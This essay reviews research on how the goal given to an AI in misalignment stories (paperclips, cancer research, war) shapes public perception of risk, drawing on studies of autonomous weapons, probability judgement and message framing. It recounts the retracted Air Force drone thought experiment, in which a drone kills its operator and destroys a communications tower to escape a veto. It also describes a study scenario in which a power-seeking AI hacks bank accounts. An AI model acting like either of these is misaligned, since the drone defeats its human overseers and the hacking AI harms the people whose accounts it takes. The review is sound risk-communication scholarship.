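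| Group of applications | Published value | Published risk | Value if swapped | Risk if swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political propaganda chatbots | 3.90 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 3.90 |
| Targeted advertising, user profiling, face recognition and others | 3.38 | 2.27 | 2.27 | 3.38 |
| Self-driving cars, voice assistants, customer service and others | 3.07 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 3.07 |
| Surgery, diagnosis and drug combination | 2.73 | 3.85 | 3.85 | 2.73 |
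| Translation, speech-to-text, traffic management and air fares | 2.35 | 3.45 | 3.45 | 2.35 |
| Chess | 1.60 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 1.60 |

In the published results, the public rates propaganda chatbots as the most valuable and least risky use of AI, and automatic translation as more dangerous than user profiling. Gabbiadini and colleagues suggest that people may not understand how chatbots can manipulate opinion. A mix-up of labels is a simpler explanation, and it would also explain the surprising result about medicine. This is an inference from the published figures, but it is strong enough that the study is not reliable evidence that people find medical AI especially frightening. If the labels were swapped, people rated medical AI as the most valuable group and slightly less risky than average, as the affect heuristic predicts.

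Other research does find that people are reluctant to use medical AI. Gabbiadini and colleagues cite Longoni and others, who propose that patients worry an algorithm will overlook what is unusual about their own case. That concern is about personal care and may not apply to an AI researching a cure.

People's politics also affect how they see medical AI. Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, ran five studies, mostly with Americans. In the first, with 400 people, those who were more socially conservative thought it riskier to rely on AI for medical tasks and for driving. An increase of one standard deviation in conservatism went with modest increases in perceived risk, of 0.14 standard deviations for medical tasks and 0.22 for driving.

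Castelo and Ward expected conservatism to affect trust in AI only when a mistake could have serious consequences. They had people rate how consequential 27 tasks were, from -50 to 50. Diagnosing disease was rated highest, at 39, and evaluating jokes lowest, at -24. Another 417 people then said how much they would trust AI with each task. More conservative people trusted it less with the consequential tasks, though the difference was tiny, and there was no reliable difference for the other tasks.

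Their third study is unusually close to a test of example goals. All 502 participants in the analysis read the same short description of AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to consider either an AI that recommends music or an AI that drives a car. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average perceived risk was 21 for music and 64 for driving. Conservatism predicted perceived risk for the driving AI but not for the music AI.

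Changing an AI's task can greatly change how risky people think it is. This doesn't show that changing the goal in a misalignment story would do the same, because the tasks differ in the harm they can do, from a fatal car crash to a bad song. In stories where the paperclip machine and the cancer machine both kill everyone, the possible harm is equal. But a reader who judges an AI by the harm its task usually involves might at first think a paperclip machine is about as dangerous as a music recommender. The storyteller then has more persuading to do than with a medical machine, whose mistakes obviously matter. On this evidence, cancer could be the more alarming goal because people take medicine seriously, which is a separate reason from betrayal.

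In the last two studies, Castelo and Ward kept the technology the same and changed the moral argument for it. One text supported AI in healthcare because it would give people fairer access to treatment. Another appealed to values that conservatives tend to emphasize, for example by stressing that AI would reduce the number of diseased and infected people. The second text did not make conservatives more supportive, and in the fourth study it made liberals less supportive than the fairness argument did. In the fifth study, which included only conservatives, the choice of argument did not reliably affect how risky they thought medical AI was. A noble purpose may therefore reassure people less than the affect heuristic suggests, although the studies only compared good purposes with each other, not with a pointless one.

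### Weapons that choose their own targets

The closest available evidence about war as an example goal comes from research on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. This research shows that people who fear a dangerous machine don't always oppose it.

Earlier polls had found that most Americans opposed autonomous weapons, but those polls gave no military context. The political scientist Michael Horowitz added some in two survey experiments, reported in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). People became significantly more supportive of developing the weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups might be developing them. They also became much more willing to use the weapons when this would protect American troops.

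A war story can therefore make readers afraid of both the machine and the enemy. Those who mainly fear the machine may want nobody to build it, while those who mainly fear the enemy may want their own side to build it first, without necessarily thinking it is safe. Horowitz measured support, and people can support a weapon they think is quite likely to go wrong because they think losing the war would be worse.

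War stories also remind people of films. In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested the influence of science fiction in a survey experiment with Americans. People who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the link was stronger among those who watched a lot of science fiction. The films may have changed their minds, or people who already distrusted such machines may have enjoyed the films. Young and Carpenter expected that reminding people of popular culture before asking about weapons would strengthen the link among science fiction fans, but the reminder cancelled it.

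People may discount their fears when they notice that those fears come from fiction. If so, a war story may be more persuasive when it doesn't closely resemble *The Terminator*, since readers who recognize the plot may dismiss the argument. The paperclip machine avoids that association, but it is also obviously invented.

*Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, investigated why people object to autonomous weapons. In a survey experiment with a large sample of Americans, attitudes depended significantly on whether people believed the weapons made more errors than human-operated ones. The study found only limited evidence that people opposed them because they considered being killed by a machine undignified. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that people will respond to evidence about safety, but these errors are mostly accidents, such as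 hitting the wrong building, and a misaligned machine could be dangerous even if it always hit what it aimed at.

None of these experiments measured how likely people thought a weapon was to acquire a goal of its own. They are good evidence that the military situation affects support for autonomous weapons, but only indirect evidence about whether a military goal would make misalignment seem more likely or more serious.

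### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a story about a misaligned weapon at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The story became international news that year. In the heading above its published summary of the story, the society asked whether Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, was already here.

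According to the summary, Hamilton said the Air Force had trained an AI drone in a simulation to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. The drone earned points for destroying them, but a human operator had the final say and sometimes told it not to attack. Because these orders kept it from earning points, he said, the drone killed the operator. The trainers then taught it that it would lose points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to stop its attacks.

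The drone story explains misalignment more concisely than any paperclip story. The goal is simple, and it is easy to see how getting the operator out of the way would help the drone achieve it. The story also addresses the common suggestion that the makers should add another rule, because the trainers add one and the drone gets around it.

The story also doesn't make sense if the drone needed the operator's permission to attack, because killing the operator would leave it with no permission and no way to earn more points. The story works only if the drone could attack unless someone told it to stop, and if the simulation awarded points for attacks that nobody had approved. The simulation would also have had to include the operator and the tower as things the drone could destroy. Kaufman's sceptics asked similar questions about other examples, but such questions are easy to miss when an Air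 Force colonel seems to be describing something that happened.

The summary spread on social media at the beginning of June, and news outlets in several countries reported it. An Air Force spokeswoman, Ann Stefanek, quickly denied it, telling the news site *Insider* that the Air Force had not run any such simulation and that Hamilton's remarks appeared to have been taken out of context. On June 2 the society added a correction, in which Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run the experiment and wouldn't need to in order to see that the outcome was plausible.

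His explanation is more convincing than the spokeswoman's because the summary quoted him as saying that "we" were training the drone. It is hard to think of a context where that wouldn't describe a real simulation. Some outlets updated their reports, and *Vice* changed its headline to say that he had misspoken.

A drone story spread around the world in days, which no paperclip story has ever done, but that doesn't show how many people believed it or that war is the most persuasive example goal. Some people share a story because it frightens them, and others because it is funny or because they want to point out that it is false. Editors may choose a story because they expect it to attract readers, whether or not those readers will find it convincing. Even someone who believed every word might have concluded only that the Air Force should test its drones more carefully.

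The goal was also only one of several reasons for the attention. The story came from a senior officer with a relevant job, and people thought he was reporting a real test. If a colonel had announced that a logistics AI had killed a simulated warehouse manager to order more paperclips, that would probably have been news as well. Most of the news value disappeared with the correction, although the drone, its goal and the reasoning had not changed. That suggests the story was newsworthy because it seemed to be evidence from a real test. To find out whether the military goal made it more believable, a researcher would have to present the military and paperclip versions both as thought experiments, or both as real, and ask people how believable they found each one.

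### A weapon is meant to kill

In a story about an AI with the goal of winning a war, the first death may mean that the AI is working as intended. As these invented cases show, readers can't tell whether the AI is misaligned until they know who wanted which deaths.

| What the weapon does | Did the people in charge want this? | What kind of problem it is |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys an enemy missile site, as ordered | Yes | No misalignment, though readers may object to the war |
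| Massacres civilians because a commander orders it | Yes | Misuse |
| Attacks a bus that it has mistaken for a tank | No | An error in recognizing targets |
| Kills its operator to prevent a veto | No | Misalignment |
| Wins the war, then attacks anyone who might ever reverse the victory | No | Misalignment |

People are right to fear the massacre, but making the weapon more obedient wouldn't prevent it and could help the commander carry it out more reliably. Preventing misuse requires laws, treaties and control over who has the weapons. These measures wouldn't be enough in the last two cases, where even a decent government with a lawful purpose could lose control of its own machine.

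The bus example is a different problem because the weapon has the right goal but a false belief about what is in front of it. Better cameras might correct that belief, but they would only make a misaligned weapon more effective.

A survey that asks how dangerous a machine built to win wars is will collect worries from every row of the table. A higher score than for a paperclip machine could mean that the goal of winning wars makes misalignment seem more likely, but it could equally mean that people distrust generals. Asking participants to explain their answers, and asking directly whether the machine did what its makers intended, would help distinguish these explanations.

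Writers can avoid some of the confusion by choosing the victims carefully. Hamilton's drone attacks its own side, which almost nobody could mistake for obedience. This also makes betrayal relevant again, because in Koehler and Gershoff's experiments people saw treason by a military officer as a greater betrayal than treason by an orchestra conductor, who has no special duty to protect the country. A weapon that turns on the soldiers it was built to protect may provoke the same anger as a medical machine that turns on its patients, even though people feel differently about war and medicine.

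## How vivid detail changes judgements of likelihood

Psychologists have found that people often judge an outcome more likely when they can picture how it would come about. A story about a cancer-research AI that runs secret trials on patients is much easier to picture than the general warning that "AI might cause a catastrophe". But the story can't be more likely to come true than the warning, because it requires AI to cause a catastrophe and every detail to be right as well, including the goal.

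The probability that A and B both happen is never greater than the probability that A happens (P(A and B) ≤ P(A)). Adding B leaves the probability unchanged if A could not happen without B, and otherwise lowers it.

### The arithmetic of a cancer story

The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Claim | How to work it out | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe this century | Assumed | 4% |
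| A cancer-research AI causes it | 5% of those catastrophes | 0.2% |
| A cancer-research AI causes it by running secret trials | A quarter of the 0.2% | 0.05% |

On these numbers, the general claim is 80 times as likely as the full story. Suppose a reader puts the general claim at 1% and the story at 2%. At least one of those estimates must be wrong, though the rule doesn't show which. The story may have drawn attention to a danger the reader had overlooked, in which case the general estimate should go up, but only slightly, because leaving out secret cancer trials entirely would lower it by just 0.05 percentage points.

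Rejecting the story should make equally little difference. A reader who becomes certain that no medical AI will ever run secret trials should lower their estimate of an AI catastrophe only from 4% to about 3.95%, because the rest of the probability comes from other routes. Eighty mutually exclusive stories, each with a probability of 0.05%, would account for the whole 4%. A reader could correctly dismiss each of the eighty as very unlikely and wrongly conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

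In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) warned that people who judge probability by imagining scenarios will favour an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding. They will underrate an equally probable outcome that could come about in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan failing. A misalignment disaster would usually be the failure of somebody's plan, so people who judge this way may underrate its probability.

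### Forecasters and the invasion of Poland

Tversky and Kahneman used the term "conjunction fallacy" for judging "A and B" to be more probable than A alone. They tested for it in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, where most of the 115 participants were analysts who made forecasts for a living. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high.

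The table includes a similar question about oil and a flood question that the researchers had asked 245 students. The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high guesses.

| Outcome | Average estimate | Estimate with a possible cause added | The added cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | 0.47% | Russia invades Poland |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | 0.36% | Oil prices rise dramatically |
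| A North American flood drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | 3.1% | An earthquake in California |

Nobody in these experiments judged both versions, so no individual contradicted himself. The forecasters who read about Poland may also have reasonably raised their estimates because they had been reminded of a possible cause. The mistake would then be the other group's, for not thinking of Poland themselves. In either case, the added cause made the outcome seem more likely, which is what matters most to someone choosing an example goal.

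The error also appears when people see both statements together. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Of these students, 58% chose the second answer. When the question combined one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age, the figure fell to 29%. So detail seems most persuasive when it helps to explain the outcome. On this evidence, a story about a cancer machine running secret trials should become more convincing if it explains why the machine runs them than if it names the city where they take place.

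*The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* reports that the conjunction effect is robust across different populations and tasks, but *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* points out that it has no generally accepted explanation. Some researchers suspect that participants misread the question. *From is to ought, and back* lists several possible misreadings, including taking "A and B" to mean "B, assuming A". A reader who gives the cancer story 2% may likewise be estimating how likely a disaster would be if somebody built such a machine. That would not be an error, but a researcher who took the answer at face value would think the story had made catastrophe seem more likely.

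### A motive for the machine

In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 171 students read about Mr. P., a mild-mannered importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked possible conclusions of a police investigation by likelihood. Half the students had "killed one of his employees" on their list. The others had "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police", which is a narrower claim, since Mr. P. might have killed for some other reason. Yet 50% of the students whose list included the motive ranked the killing as more likely than Mr. P. being a drug addict, compared with 23% of the students whose list didn't.

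Tversky and Kahneman concluded from this and similar problems that mentioning a motive tends to make an act seem more probable if the motive explains the act reasonably well, seems fairly likely in itself, and would not have occurred to people already. In a story about misaligned AI, the AI's goal serves as the motive.

Curing cancer meets all three conditions well. It gives a machine an understandable reason to experiment on people, plenty of organisations want a cure, and few people who hear "AI catastrophe" will already be thinking of medical research. Making paperclips is not an obvious motive either, but many listeners find it unlikely and a poor explanation. Winning a war explains killing very well, but films have made it familiar, so mentioning it may add little. Tversky and Kahneman suggested a similar reason for the smaller effect in the oil question, where a fall in consumption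 already brings high prices to mind.

By this reasoning, the cancer example should make a catastrophe sound most plausible, whereas the proportionality bias seen in studies of assassinations suggests that the war example should. Both predictions come from experiments that did not involve AI.

### Imagining an election

People may find an outcome more likely after merely imagining it. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested this before the 1976 American presidential election. He asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. The students who imagined Carter winning considered his victory more likely than the other students did.

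In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a champion college football team having a good or a bad season. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but did not change their predictions of its record. In both experiments, Carroll also asked some students to explain the imagined result, which added nothing to the effect of imagining it. He attributed the results to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

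Carroll's students could easily picture an election night, but few people can picture a superintelligence taking over the world. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, by Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, reports that imagining a disease can make people think they are more likely to catch it if they find this easy, and less likely if they find it hard. If the same is true of AI, asking readers to imagine a takeover without giving them enough help could leave them less worried than before.

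Setting the story in a hospital or a drug company would help people picture some of it, since they know roughly what goes on there, but it won't help them picture how the machine gets from the laboratory to controlling the world's power stations. Imagining a good outcome also makes it seem more likely. A cancer story usually begins with people hoping for a cure, so it may make both the cure and the catastrophe seem more likely.

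### One victim or many

An experiment led by Tabi Ward for an honours thesis compared short stories about individual victims of AI with versions that used statistics to describe the scale of the same problem. The stories covered several kinds of harm, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Ward's team drafted them with ChatGPT, then edited them to keep everything else as similar as possible. Each of the 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

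Every story increased concern, and stories about an individual increased it slightly more. Given the sample size, the reported difference (b = 0.06, p = 0.016) is at most about a tenth of a standard deviation.

Ward's team attributed the difference to vividness. Participants rated how vivid the stories were, and these ratings statistically accounted for about two thirds of the gap in concern. The text of the researchers' summary describes the individual stories as more vivid, but a graph caption describes them as less vivid. The caption is probably wrong, because people were more concerned after the individual stories than after the statistical ones, and vividness is more likely to raise concern than to reduce it.

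The experiment doesn't establish that vividness caused the extra concern, because the researchers varied the victim and only measured vividness. Readers may have called a story vivid because it had already upset them. The researchers also didn't ask readers how likely the harms were, so the result could reflect a change in perceived severity rather than likelihood.

The team suggested that people who want to raise concern replace examples like Yudkowsky's, about duplicating a strawberry, with ones that are easier to imagine, such as AIs earning money to rent more computers until there are billions of them. The advice may be sound, but it goes beyond the experiment, since neither example has an individual victim. One reader objected that Yudkowsky used the strawberry to illustrate a technical difficulty, not to frighten anyone. Another doubted that the findings apply to AI takeover, because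 making such scenarios more specific seems to backfire.

### Trouble with the identifiable-victim effect

The experiment built on the identifiable-victim effect from research on charity, in which people are more willing to help a particular person than an unidentified or statistical one. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, found this effect even when people learned nothing about the victim. Participants were more willing to compensate others for losing money if the losers had already been chosen at random than if they were about to be. Participants had nothing extra to picture when the losers had already been chosen, so identifying a victim is different from making a story vivid.

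*Compassion Fade* describes an experiment by Kogut and Ritov in which people reported more distress and compassion for a single identified sick child than for a group of eight. But when other researchers repeated the experiment with 1,835 Americans, participants reported similar sympathy for one child and for eight, and said they would donate similar amounts. Giving the children Russian names and describing them as Russian slightly reduced both.

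Maier and colleagues failed to replicate a well-known 2007 experiment, estimating an effect of zero, according to *Sympathy and callousness*, a page by the research-replication project FORRT. *The elusive power of the individual victim* also found no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many. Lee and Feeley combined 41 earlier results and found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed those results to account for journals' tendency to publish positive findings, the correlation fell to 0.002.

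*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) found, in five studies with 7,996 people, that identifying a victim affected people's feelings but did not increase how much they were willing to give. In one of the studies, a personal letter from the parents of a child with cancer produced stronger feelings than a description of a hospital's work, yet people offered less money. A story about an AI's victims could similarly move readers without changing what they believe or support. However, donating money is different from being concerned, so these studies are not enough reason to dismiss the AI result.

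### Vivid, realistic or moving

Stories can vary separately in how easy they are to picture, how realistic they are, and how much feeling they stir. The sentences in this table are invented, and the ratings are rough guesses.

| Sentence | Easy to picture | Resembles real events | Stirs feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine covers the Moon in paperclips | Yes | No | Hardly |
| A drug company's AI books more computing time than its task needs | Hardly | Yes | Hardly |
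| A medical AI secretly gives a girl called Ana a tumour | Yes | In part | Strongly |
| A military AI adjusts the priority of a supply convoy | Somewhat | Yes | Slightly |

The paperclip example is vivid, and the image of a planet covered in paperclips is probably one reason it became famous. People who say it sounds silly are objecting that it is unrealistic. Kaufman's acquaintances had trouble believing it, which suggests that vividness alone doesn't make a story believable.

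Vividness and emotion also affect judgements of risk separately. Efendić, a researcher at Maastricht University, distinguishes the examples of a risk that come to mind from the feelings the risk evokes, and people use both to judge risk. Replacing an example about paperclips with one about cancer research could therefore make an AI catastrophe seem likelier either because people can picture the research or because they feel strongly about cancer. It could also seem likelier because people know that companies want to do such research.

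A story that makes a risk feel close may still not change anyone's opinion. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested personalised simulations of two long-term risks, one involving science funding and the other satellites. The simulations made both risks feel close but changed attitudes less reliably. People's views on science funding were already more settled. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites in the previous two years, and participants' political ideology explained 3.9% of the variation in their attitudes to it, compared with 0.7% for satellites. AI now gets a great deal of coverage, so a new example goal may have more influence on people who have not yet made up their minds.

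### What a listener can reject

Each detail also gives a sceptic something to object to. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky argues that a storyteller has to justify every added detail. He imagines interrupting a futurist's story about China and an arms race to ask, "how do you know it will be China?" A sceptic could likewise ask the writer of a story about misaligned AI how they know it will involve cancer, or paperclips. The writer doesn't know, so it makes sense to give the story a low probability, but that is a poor reason to reject the general claim.

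Leaving details out is also risky, because people fill them in themselves. *What I don’t know can hurt you* (2024) reports four experiments with 1,563 Americans about a pilot who can bomb a dangerous enemy target only by also killing a bystander. More than twice as many people endorsed the bombing when they did not know who the bystander was as when they knew it was an innocent civilian. They tended to assume that the unknown person was an enemy. Seeing the bystander's photograph and family history made people less willing to endorse the bombing. If a story about a military AI mentions only "casualties", readers may likewise assume that the AI killed its intended targets, and so miss the misalignment.

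## Experiments on the wording of AI risk messages

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that changes only an AI's goal and then asks people how likely or how serious misalignment is. Myers and Everett varied how intelligent the AI was, and Castelo and Ward varied what job it did, using music and driving. Other researchers have varied who gave the AI its goal, how human it sounded, and whether a message was about extinction or unemployment. One survey asked 325 people how plausible and how probable they found scenarios of AI deception from Bostrom's 2014 book, but it compared people with different personalities rather than AIs with different goals.

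These experiments suggest that a short text usually doesn't change opinions about AI very much, and that researchers can easily end up measuring something other than belief. They can't show whether an example about paperclips or one about cancer will seem more believable.

### When the machine picks its own goal

The experiment closest to a direct test varies who chose the goal. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American participants a short story in which an AI hacks bank accounts and people lose money. In one version, a user orders the AI to make money by hacking. In another, the user only asks it to make money, and the AI decides to hack. In a third, the AI also chooses the goal. It starts to seek power, concludes that money would give it more influence over society, and hacks the accounts to get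 that money.

Just over 50 people read each version, then rated the AI and the user from 0 to 100.

| Average rating | User chose goal and method | User chose goal, AI chose method | AI chose both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame for the AI | 47.4 | 73.7 | 73.2 |
| Blame for the user | 86.7 | 49.7 | 49.4 |
| How far the AI caused the loss | 62.2 | 79.5 | 78.1 |
| How far the AI could foresee the loss | 51.9 | 68.9 | 69.3 |

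The user who asks for money and gets it through a crime is in much the same position as the factory owner who asks for paperclips. The third version is closer to Yudkowsky's account of the paperclip machine, in which nobody chose the goal. Participants blamed the AI almost equally in these two versions. Perhaps people don't much care where a machine's goal came from, as long as nobody told the machine to do harm.

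The groups were too small to establish this. If answers varied as much as they did in the researchers' first study, the true difference in blame could be about nine points in either direction. The self-chosen goal also differed in content, since the third AI wanted influence and the second only had to make money. Most importantly, participants knew the hack had happened, so they were judging responsibility for it rather than how likely an AI is to do such a thing.

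Two of the later studies suggest that story details other than the AI's goal can affect whom people hold responsible, which makes example goals harder to compare. In one, Carro and Lagnado added a company that had released the AI without testing its security. Participants then held the user less responsible, but their view of the AI hardly changed. In the other, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that plans and a tool that acts. When the AI chose the method, the average rating of how far the user had caused the loss was 25.0, compared with 50.9 in the original story, although the user had made the same request. The researchers recruited the two groups separately, and the later participants were about eight years older on average, so the description may not explain the whole gap. Still, people could easily respond differently to a cancer story that mentions a laboratory's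 language model and its robots than to a paperclip story that mentions only "the AI", for reasons unrelated to the goals.

### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three much larger experiments, with 10,800 participants in total. Critics had argued that talk of AI wiping out humanity draws attention away from present problems like biased decisions and misinformation. To test this, the researchers randomly assigned people to read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential threats, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

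The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. The third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

In their first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked only about what they called capability, or how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. They then realized that people might be confusing how likely a problem was with how much it would matter. In the second experiment, they instead asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In the third, they asked all three questions. The likelihood question measures perceived plausibility, and the impact question is close to perceived severity.

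The table shows the effects of reading the existential headlines, compared with reading no headlines. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed by chance if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually look for a p-value below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect in points | p-value | p-value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
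| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | 0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| The same | Third, 1 to 5 | 0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| The same | Third, 1 to 10 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | 0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| The same | Third, 1 to 5 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| The same | Third, 1 to 10 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
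| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| The same | Third, 1 to 10 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | -0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| The same | Third, 1 to 10 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so even if headlines had no effect, three or four tests would be expected to pass the 0.05 threshold by chance. Correcting for this raises the p-values, and most of the effects in the table then look unreliable. The main exception is the rise in AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm, which appeared in both experiments that used the five-point scale.

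That rise was modest and depended on the answer scale. In the third experiment, the headlines moved answers by about 6% of the available range on the five-point scale, but only about 3% on the ten-point scale.

Hoes and Gilardi's results support their conclusion that the existential headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The results are less helpful for choosing an example goal, because the main article doesn't report how the headlines affected the perceived likelihood or impact of existential harm, although the third experiment measured both. The capability question can't replace these measures because, as the researchers noticed, someone who gives a higher answer after reading about extinction may think that AI could cause it without thinking that it will.

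Participants considered existential harm less likely than immediate harm but rated the two about equal in impact. This is surprising if they took extinction literally. Perhaps "significant" is too vague a word, or perhaps people find it hard to rate an outcome they don't believe in. In either case, a severity question that gets similar answers for the end of humanity and for misinformation would probably not detect a difference between two stories that both end in extinction.

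### A sentence, a picture or a packet of articles

Five headlines are a fairly strong treatment. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested single sentences. In March 2020, the researchers gave 1,936 American adults a definition of AI and randomly added a hopeful sentence about AI solving the world's problems, a warning that it "could spell the end of humanity", both, or neither. They also randomly assigned participants to see pictures of everyday products (an Amazon Echo and the logo of Apple's Siri), friendly real robots, or villains from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films, or to see no picture.

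The researchers then measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4 by asking about its development, public funding for research, and a ban. Average support was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.50 after no sentence, and 2.41 after the warning. The hopeful and warning groups differed reliably from each other (d = 0.17), but neither differed reliably from the group that read no sentence.

The pictures had no clear effect by themselves, but they did make a difference in combination with the text. Support ranged from 2.70 for the hopeful sentence beside Siri and the Echo to 2.22 for the warning beside the film villains. These are the highest and lowest of 16 combinations, with about 120 people in each, so the true gap is probably smaller. Still, a picture of a Terminator seems likely to reinforce a story about a military AI more than one about paperclips, so researchers comparing the two stories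 should leave pictures out.

As in Horowitz's research on autonomous weapons, these answers are about support, which people can give to a technology they don't think is safe.

A longer text can have a larger effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), one group of 97 Americans answered questions before and after reading the "Doomsday packet", excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI. Afterwards they thought AI's effect on society was less positive and had less confidence in safety testing. For the question about AI's effect on society, the paper reports a Bayes factor of about 147,000, meaning the data were that many times as probable if opinions had shifted as if they hadn't.

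The result was inconclusive for the questions about humans losing control of AI, which are the closest to misalignment. Hou and colleagues also asked different questions about control before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, so any change in the answers is harder to interpret.

The Doomsday packet was a side test. In the main experiment, 718 people read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half of the versions described the systems in human-like terms, for example by saying that nobody fully understands how the models "think", and half avoided such terms. The wording made little or no difference. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, 12 of the 13 measures favoured the hypothesis of no effect, and the other was inconclusive.

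Writers can probably worry a little less about saying that a machine "wants" paperclips. But changing the goal from paperclips to cancer changes what happens in the story, not just its wording. Hou and colleagues suggest that readers may respond more to a text's substance than to its wording, so their main result is no reason to think that example goals don't matter.

The same distinction helps interpret a set of tests in FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). Between July 2022 and March 2023, the institute showed 7,867 American adults one of 32 short messages, or no message, and compared their answers. The messages concerned bias in AI, not misalignment. A message comparing biased AI to an echo of society's prejudices did not reliably change how much people agreed that biased generative AI causes harm. When a message used the same metaphor but added that AI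 serves the interests of the powerful, agreement was 6.5% higher than among people shown no message.

Both messages use the echo metaphor, so the added claim about power probably had more effect than the metaphor. A new example goal also adds claims about the world, such as that a drug company would build the machine. However, the institute compared each message with no message and did not compare the two echo messages with each other. It also tested 32 messages on several outcomes each, so some of the differences are bound to be due to chance.

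FrameWorks also tested two messages about the people who design, train and check AI systems. Readers of these messages agreed less that AI doesn't need humans, by about 4% and 6%, but only one of the two results was statistically significant. The institute counts this as correcting a misconception, and the belief was mistaken about the systems of that time. The same message might make readers less likely to believe a story in which a machine gets rid of its makers.

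### Compelling and convincing

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that governments won't regulate AI properly without public pressure, and they wanted to know which messages would produce it. They are open about wanting the public to demand new laws, which is a different aim from explaining misalignment.

In October 2025, researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the participant picked the most and least compelling. From these choices, the researchers calculated how compelling each message was compared with the others.

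The jobs theme did best, children also did well, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups of the public, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that it did poorly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond weakly to dangers they can't connect with their own lives. These explanations are reasonable, but the test did not examine them.

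The extinction messages ranked last, but the method only compares messages with each other, so all 18 could still be persuasive. A parent might think that AI has a serious chance of killing everyone and still find a message about chatbots harming children more compelling, because that harm is already happening and a petition might stop it. Someone can also sign a petition about a risk they consider remote.

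In this test, the mental health theme scored badly mainly because of one message, in which somebody says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average score was zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. The same problem could affect any comparison of example goals. If a researcher writes only one story about curing cancer and readers dislike it, they may be reacting to that story rather than to the goal. Writing several stories for each goal would help separate the two.

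The research group AI Impacts found more direct evidence that an argument people rate as compelling does not always persuade them. It polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a new estimate.

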